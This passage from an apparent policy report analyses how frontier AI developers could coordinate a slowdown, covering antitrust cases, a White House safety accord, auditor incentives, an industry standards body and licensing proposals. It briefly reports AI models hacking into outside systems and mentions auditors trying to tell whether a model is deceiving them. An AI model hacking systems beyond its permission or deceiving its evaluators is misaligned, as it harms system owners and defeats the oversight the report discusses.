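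Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### The engineers and the carmakers

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the case that worries American lawyers most. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Under the rule of reason, a court may consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good. The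 justices called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and left it to Congress to decide whether an industry is too dangerous for competition.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. The size of the risk is a real difference, but the harm to outsiders is a weaker argument. Most people who drive over a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, and the court still rejected the engineering society's rule.

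The European Commission's 2021 decision on carmakers is closer to AI pacing because it concerned the development of a technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had worked on a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more fluid, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and shared an understanding of how much fluid an average car would use. The Commission found that they could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required, but had avoided competing to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

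It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The Commission also told the companies which forms of cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and joint work on software for dosing the fluid. AI developers could similarly distinguish between sharing a testing tool and agreeing on how good their models should be.

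Developers would argue that they are holding back a technology that could harm the public, whereas the carmakers held back one that protected it. In practice the two kinds of restraint can be hard to separate, because a pact to slow down research might also delay better safeguards, and a common safety standard could become a ceiling. The public may gain if five developers agree that a model should resist 95% of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but if they also agree not to aim for 99%, they are holding back protection as the carmakers did.

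### A lawsuit within a week

The four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on September 18, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent everyone who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

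Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. By September 15, OpenAI was saying it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

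In their complaint, the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The case looks weak if it rests only on the public statements. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is much vaguer than promising to do it, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. The possible damages are large, but the companies could bear them. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions by 5%. The subscribers would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million after damages are tripled, which is little compared with their spending on computing.

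The lawsuit could still make developers more cautious, because it was so easy to bring. It also gives their lawyers a reason to advise against discussing coordination publicly, and governments and the public would then know less about it.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

An official's signature alone would not give developers the antitrust "waiver" that Amodei mentions. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their joint buying programme. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity unless a statute authorized it. A voluntary agreement made at the White House therefore doesn't protect developers by itself, but several other routes offer some protection.

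| Route | Who must act | Protection from lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines, review letters and advisory opinions | Justice Department or FTC | Shows how the agency is likely to act; doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Joint-research statute | Developers, by notifying both agencies | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President or an agency acting for the president, with the attorney general | A defence for companies that keep to the agreement |
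| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | A defence for companies that can prove they meet its conditions |
| Government mandate | Congress, or a regulator it has authorized | No violation in obeying the law |

**Advance guidance.** A group of developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to sue over a planned agreement. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. An article in Just Security argues that both processes often take months, which is too long for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. But the agencies can choose to move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

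The agencies can also publish general guidelines. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting research collaborations whose members have a combined market share of no more than 25%. That might help start-ups, but OpenAI and Anthropic together would almost certainly exceed the limit.

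The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects research ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing an agreement. A Just Security article describes it as unsuitable for quick, informal exchanges between researchers. More fundamentally, the act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, so developers could use it to set up a shared safety laboratory but not to slow down their own work.

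The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or an agency acting for the president, bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The law defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after a fixed period unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods.

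The Trump administration could open this route without a new law. But the act mainly helps companies produce and distribute things the country needs, and using it to limit AI development would stretch that purpose. A court might accept that a pause protects power grids and banks from cyberattacks, but a general slowdown would be harder to justify on those grounds.

A bill introduced on July 23 by senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would create a safe harbour from antitrust suits for some coordination. Representative Bob Latta had offered an earlier version in the House as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The House version of the July bill has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

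The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, loss of human oversight and dangerous self-improvement by AI. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of models, after sending the Justice Department a notice that names the risk and describes the restriction.

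If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. A developer that also wanted to save money before selling shares might fail that test. The attorney general could ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it was likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up.

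If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, none of them would need an agreement. Felstead considers such a mandate the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Developers can legally campaign for one together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors to lobby jointly.

### What developers asked for and what officials answered

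In 2024, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency for guidance on safety coordination, but the antitrust agencies withdrew their old guidelines that December and had not replaced them by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but not against AI's wider dangers. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

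The September requests got a colder response. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

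People outside the administration are suspicious too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts for their views in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One preferred regulation, thinking that developers had already shown they couldn't be trusted with safety.

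### Is the legal fear exaggerated?

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption supports this view. Some companies may also use antitrust risk as an excuse for not helping their rivals.

Just Security's essay argues that uncertainty about antitrust law deters companies even from conduct the law would probably allow. According to the essay, employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they don't collaborate more. The writers helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff–Banks bill, so they aren't neutral, and outsiders can't check private remarks. Meserole's public testimony is better evidence, though the forum also has an interest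 in looser rules.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about threats because of antitrust advice. The agencies said that antitrust law shouldn't stop legitimate sharing, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law in 2015. According to Just Security, the law may have changed little about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain about what they could share. The law needs periodic renewal, and in February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

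Companies' fear of antitrust liability seems exaggerated for sharing safety research, and official guidance might be enough to reassure them. The fear is well founded for an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI, and guidance would help much less there because antitrust agencies can't stop a customer from suing or change how courts apply the Sherman Act.

### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

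Developers could profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe, so their support for an agreement is poor evidence that the public needs one. They could spend less on chips and researchers, and keep selling their existing models for longer without cutting prices. In Gan's model, the common rule is the one that maximizes the developers' joint profits, which is also a cartel's goal.

The terms of an agreement can show whether it restricts competition only in response to a danger. A pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when the developers fix the problem is tied to a danger. By contrast, a promise to release no more than one model a year would restrict competition whether or not the models were dangerous.

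The Schiff–Banks bill guards against abuse mainly by making companies prove their purpose in court. Its explicit provision that it doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets applies only to the part on sharing information, though companies would struggle to show that a price agreement served only security. The bill doesn't require the Justice Department to approve a joint delay or set a date for it to end. The notice to the department would also be secret, so customers might not know there was a delay to challenge. Congress could reduce these risks by requiring officials at the meetings and a fixed expiry date, as the Defense Production Act does.

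Even a well-written exemption from competition law would only allow developers to agree to slow down, without requiring any of them to join. If four American developers signed a pact to slow down and SpaceXAI refused, the four would have to choose between falling behind SpaceXAI and abandoning the pact.

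## Company pledges, outside audits and standards bodies

A company that promises the government that it will test its own models makes no agreement with its rivals, so it takes little antitrust risk. Governments have collected such promises since 2023. Newer proposals would add outside auditors, an industry-run standards body, or state-licensed private regulators. Under all of these arrangements, private organizations would do most of the checking of developers.

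### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test new models, protect the models' weights from theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The promises weren't binding. They covered only future models more capable than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Nine more companies joined later.

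Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since companies have reasons to keep security details private. Without that disclosure, though, the public couldn't tell which companies had kept their promise.

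The promises that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to restraint. The companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), agreed to publish how they would measure their models' risks. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary as saying that, in extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce.

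Twelve companies went on to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding, and a company could reasonably dispute some of them. But the companies generally hadn't specified which capabilities would make them pause development, so they could hardly break a promise to pause.

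### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's name for AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord covers all five leading American developers and their main chip supplier. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House that day but didn't sign.

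Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
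3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large public companies have long organized their financial controls in much the same way. The accord's controls apply during training, so they cover internal models, at least on paper, whereas the June executive order dealt with models close to release.

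The board committee also addresses the problem of executives dismissing internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that this had happened at OpenAI months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Independent directors who heard such warnings directly could at least have asked why nobody had acted on them.

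The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. It doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find or specify who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it leaves independence and conflicts of interest undefined, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. One might pay a consultant for a week to check that its chatbot refuses a list of forbidden requests, while another lets a team like METR's read its training records for three months. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

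### What the companies have done since

The government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force and the six companies first agreed on deadlines for the accord on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

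Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. An auditor who spends January helping a company write its standards would later judge its own work, which is one of the conflicts that worry Desai. The audits also have no completion deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which Musk's company hadn't joined.

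In its first ten weeks, the accord produced a timetable, which the 2023 pledges lacked. By February, outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor, but they still won't know what the auditor saw.

### The administration's case

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. When reporters asked why the rules weren't tougher, Trump answered that the chief executives "love" America, Kanchwala reports.

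A better argument for the accord is that the companies signed it 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, while Congress had passed nothing. It also covers every leading American developer, and a company can change its controls as models change without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and companies that already have auditors and board committees would have less reason to fight a law requiring them.

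The promises may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. But a company that said only that it would "aim" to do something can fall short without clearly breaking a promise.

Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". It could also make regulation harder to pass, since legislators who oppose it can now say the industry is dealing with the problem. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

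### Why audits alone don't slow the race

Gan concludes that the accord doesn't slow the race. An audited developer still improves its chance of leading the market by finishing a month earlier, and it still bears only part of the danger it adds. Writing the four layers into law would not change either incentive.

Audits can still lower the risk at a given speed. Suppose they made safety research 50% more productive, for example by catching flaws that developers had missed. If everyone kept to the original speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 51%. But when the danger is lower, a developer loses less by hurrying. In the model, developers respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable from 50% to 78%. The probability of catastrophe then falls only to 59%, so speeding up cancels a third of the benefit.

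Gan doesn't model how the auditing works, which leaves two ways the accord might still slow developers. An audit takes time, and a board committee that received a bad report could hold a model back until the company fixed the problem. How long the directors would wait probably depends on how far ahead they thought their rivals were.

Auditors could also make the voluntary pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model easier to sustain, because an auditor with access to training would know about a secret sprint. But the sprinting company's rivals would also have to find out, and under the accord the auditor reports to that company's own directors.

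### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a more ambitious arrangement on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

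The body would design and run the tests, under a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). A coordinated slowdown goes beyond the accord because it could become a common rule.

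Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, so that the body could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power for large tests. This would help ease the government's shortage of both. A 0.1% levy on the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $105 million a year, at least ten times what Congress allotted to set up the American testing centre, CAISI.

Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and several technology investors supported the idea, Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a release from its first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry body (Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026)). Aidan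 Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who was writing them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

By late September, talks about a partnership with the government had stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were instead reportedly preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without government oversight. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) gives a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The authority would turn the companies' earlier promises into specific standards, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors, which would fill the gap that Desai found in the accord. The companies had approached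 Sriram Krishnan about running it. He had been a White House adviser on AI and, before that, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

It was undecided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the authority took over the testing, developers might get better tests, but officials would lose one of their few direct sources of knowledge about unreleased models.

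FINRA is effective mostly because of government oversight, which a purely private AI authority would lack. American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm it expels can no longer do that business. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Meta could ignore a private AI authority and lose nothing except perhaps some goodwill. If the authority tried to organize the slowdown Hassabis had in mind, its members would also face the antitrust risks of any private agreement to limit output.

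Outside oversight of an industry-run body matters even when every company is a member. In the early 1990s, many dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's industry-run predecessor did little about it. The SEC censured that body in 1996 and made it reform, but the new AI authority would have no comparable regulator above it.

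### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a proposal that keeps the state in charge of goals and leaves the methods to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents. It doesn't prescribe how developers should achieve it.
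2. Private companies or nonprofits apply for licences as regulators. Each has to convince the government that its methods will produce the required outcome.
3. The law obliges every developer to buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators, though the developer can choose which.
4. The regulator sets detailed rules for its clients, inspects them and can penalize them.
5. The government checks the regulators' results and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

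Under delegated oversight, the state sets goals and licenses private bodies to check developers. These private regulators could pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, and would have a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper tests. Officials would need to know much less about each model, because they would only have to judge whether the regulators were getting results.

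Judging private regulators by their clients' safety records could work well for common accidents. A government can count crashes by self-driving cars and compare one regulator's clients with another's after a few months. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the government wants each developer to have no more than a 0.1% chance of causing one in a year, but a lax regulator lets all five of its clients run a 1% chance. There is still about a 60% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in ten years (0.99 to the power of 50). If a strict regulator held five clients to the 0.1% limit, that chance would be about 95%. The government might not be able to wait ten years, and even if it did, a record without catastrophes would be very weak evidence of whether the regulator it had licensed was strict or lax.

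Officials would have to judge regulators on indirect signs, such as near misses and how well their tests find deliberately planted flaws. That requires much of the technical knowledge the system was supposed to let the government do without.

### California's SB 813

California considered a voluntary version of this idea in 2025. SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers that chose to apply and met their safety standards. Certified developers would have gained a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

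Hadfield and Clark's proposal would legally require developers to buy oversight, whereas SB 813 would have rewarded certified developers with protection from lawsuits. That protection would have been the same however hard the certificate was to get, so developers would have had reason to seek the easiest one. The attorney general could have withdrawn a careless certifier's designation, but only after discovering the carelessness.

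The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. SB 53, which the governor signed that autumn, leaves out private certifiers.

### When auditors compete for customers

Developers choose their own auditors and may prefer one that approves models quickly, so competition between auditors won't necessarily produce better audits at lower prices. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion whose next model would raise sales by 5%, getting that model approved 30 days sooner is worth about $200 million in revenue. The auditor's fee hardly matters by comparison, so a strict auditor can't win the client back by charging less.

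Frontier AI auditors also have very few potential clients. A firm that audits ordinary companies can afford to lose one client out of several hundred. If five developers bought all the frontier audits and one of them stopped, the profession would lose a fifth of its customers. A specialist firm with two clients would lose half its income if one left.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state regulator. In a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technicians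 to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

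A government could copy most of this for AI by collecting fees from developers, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat part of each audit. Repeating an AI audit is harder than repeating one in Gujarat, where a technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. Two expert teams can examine the same model for a month and disagree about whether it is deceiving them.

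*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, argues against paying private regulators for every violation they find. If such bounties worked, developers would learn to behave whenever regulators looked closely. The regulators would then earn nothing for looking closely and would stop investing in better methods. The study recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they turn out to have missed something they should have caught, which again depends on someone finding out what they missed.

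The simplest remedy is to have only one auditor, so that developers can't switch to another. But this gives up the innovation that Hadfield and Clark hoped to get from competition between auditors, and a mistake by the single auditor would affect the whole industry.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies took this route. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other power companies visited and graded each plant roughly every two years. The grades were secret, but the chief executives saw each other's at an annual meeting. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much the executives with bad grades disliked this.

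Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one or fewer a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also became stricter after the accident.

Embarrassment wasn't always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Private criticism worked far better once the government had shown that it would shut a plant. Even so, both INPO and the NRC could miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the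 pressure.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and before 2008 Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the business. A bond's seller chose and paid the agency that rated it. Regulators had built ratings into their rules for banks and other investors, so a seller needed a good rating whether or not anyone believed it.

Most of the complicated securities backed by home loans came from a few investment banks, which could take their next deal to another rating agency. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

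Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this failure, but separate evidence suggests that competition lowered standards. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied ordinary corporate bonds as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival. Where Fitch gained more business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

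After the crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to the riskiest kinds of deal, much as the regulator in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it, so sellers still choose and pay their agencies.

### Which conditions hold in AI

| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Rating agencies before 2008 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
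| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition between the firms under review | Little; most had regional monopolies | Strong | Strong |
| Choice of reviewer | None; INPO reviewed everyone | Three main agencies | Each developer picks its own under the accord |
| Who suffers from one firm's failure | The whole industry, as well as the public | Mainly investors and the public | The public, and rivals to some extent |
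| Government power behind the reviewer | The NRC could close a plant | Little direct supervision until 2007 | Improvised, with no published criteria |
| Knowledge of what safe practice looks like | Good | Overestimated | Poor |

INPO worked better mainly because power companies had no reason to want a lenient reviewer. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. An investment bank that got an easy rating, by contrast, sold its bonds and passed the risk to someone else. Power companies also rarely competed for customers, so they could show each other their mistakes and fixes without losing business.

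AI developers share a fate less fully than reactor owners did. A catastrophe could destroy all of them, and smaller accidents cause trouble for the whole industry, as when Democrats in Congress wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins. But a developer can also gain business from a rival's smaller accident. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, some of its customers could move to OpenAI, whereas no power company gained customers that way from Three Mile Island.

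A single standards body would stop developers from choosing their own reviewer, so Hassabis's original proposal resembles INPO more than the accord does. But the developers would still be rivals. Engineers from one power company could inspect another's reactor and bring back what they learned, whereas Anthropic won't want OpenAI's engineers inspecting its training runs. The body would need its own staff, with rules to stop them from moving straight to jobs at a developer, and they would have less operating experience than INPO's visiting engineers.

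Governments could more easily supply the missing regulator. INPO's worst grades frightened executives partly because the NRC could close a plant, and the nuclear industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership. A law could make membership of an AI standards body a condition of selling frontier models, and let a government agency stop a developer that ignored the body's findings.

Even a body with that support might not slow anyone down, because INPO never decided how many reactors the country should build or how quickly. A power company that wanted a new reactor had to apply to the NRC for a licence.

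## Mandatory approval, speed limits, liability and public ownership

No American law requires a developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. Under the arrangements below, an agency or a public owner would decide whether to allow training or release, or a court would decide who pays for the harm a model causes.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | What the decider must know | Effect on the gain from racing |
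| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | An agency or court, relying on evaluators | Developers, directly or through a shared fund | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Small, unless the standard is hard to meet |
| Waiting period | Congress, with an agency able to lengthen it | Developers, in lost time | What each developer uses its newest internal model for | Postpones it |
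| Capability limit | Nobody named yet | Mainly the leading developer | Comparable scores for every developer's best model | Removes it at the limit, until someone proves its safeguards |
| Liability | Courts, after the harm | The developer and its insurers, as far as their money goes | What caused the harm and how careful the developer was | Makes speed more expensive but leaves the prize |
| Government stakes | The government as shareholder | Taxpayers | As much as for approval, if it uses a veto | Removes it only if the government controls every developer's speed |
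| National project | The government | Taxpayers | What its own staff are doing | Ends the race at home |
| International laboratory | Member states | Member states | Whether anyone is training elsewhere | Ends the race if rival projects close |

### Anthropic's approval scheme

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes that the government regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

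1. The developer tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes the results, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted report, examines the developer's most capable models and publishes a review. The review also covers whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.
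3. A government agency checks both. It can act if the developer skipped a step, if the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or short of time or access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
4. The agency can seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

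Anthropic leaves open whether the agency could impose these penalties itself or would have to ask a court. It suggests, as one possible safeguard, that the agency act only on the failures listed in the third step and never on its own assessment of risk. That would protect developers from a hostile administration. But if the agency's experts noticed a danger that the evaluator had missed, they could not act on it until the evaluator agreed.

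Much therefore depends on the evaluators. Anthropic suggests paying them with government money or from a common industry fund, rating them on the rigour of their work, and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The regulator in Gujarat made similar changes, and its auditors reported far more truthfully.

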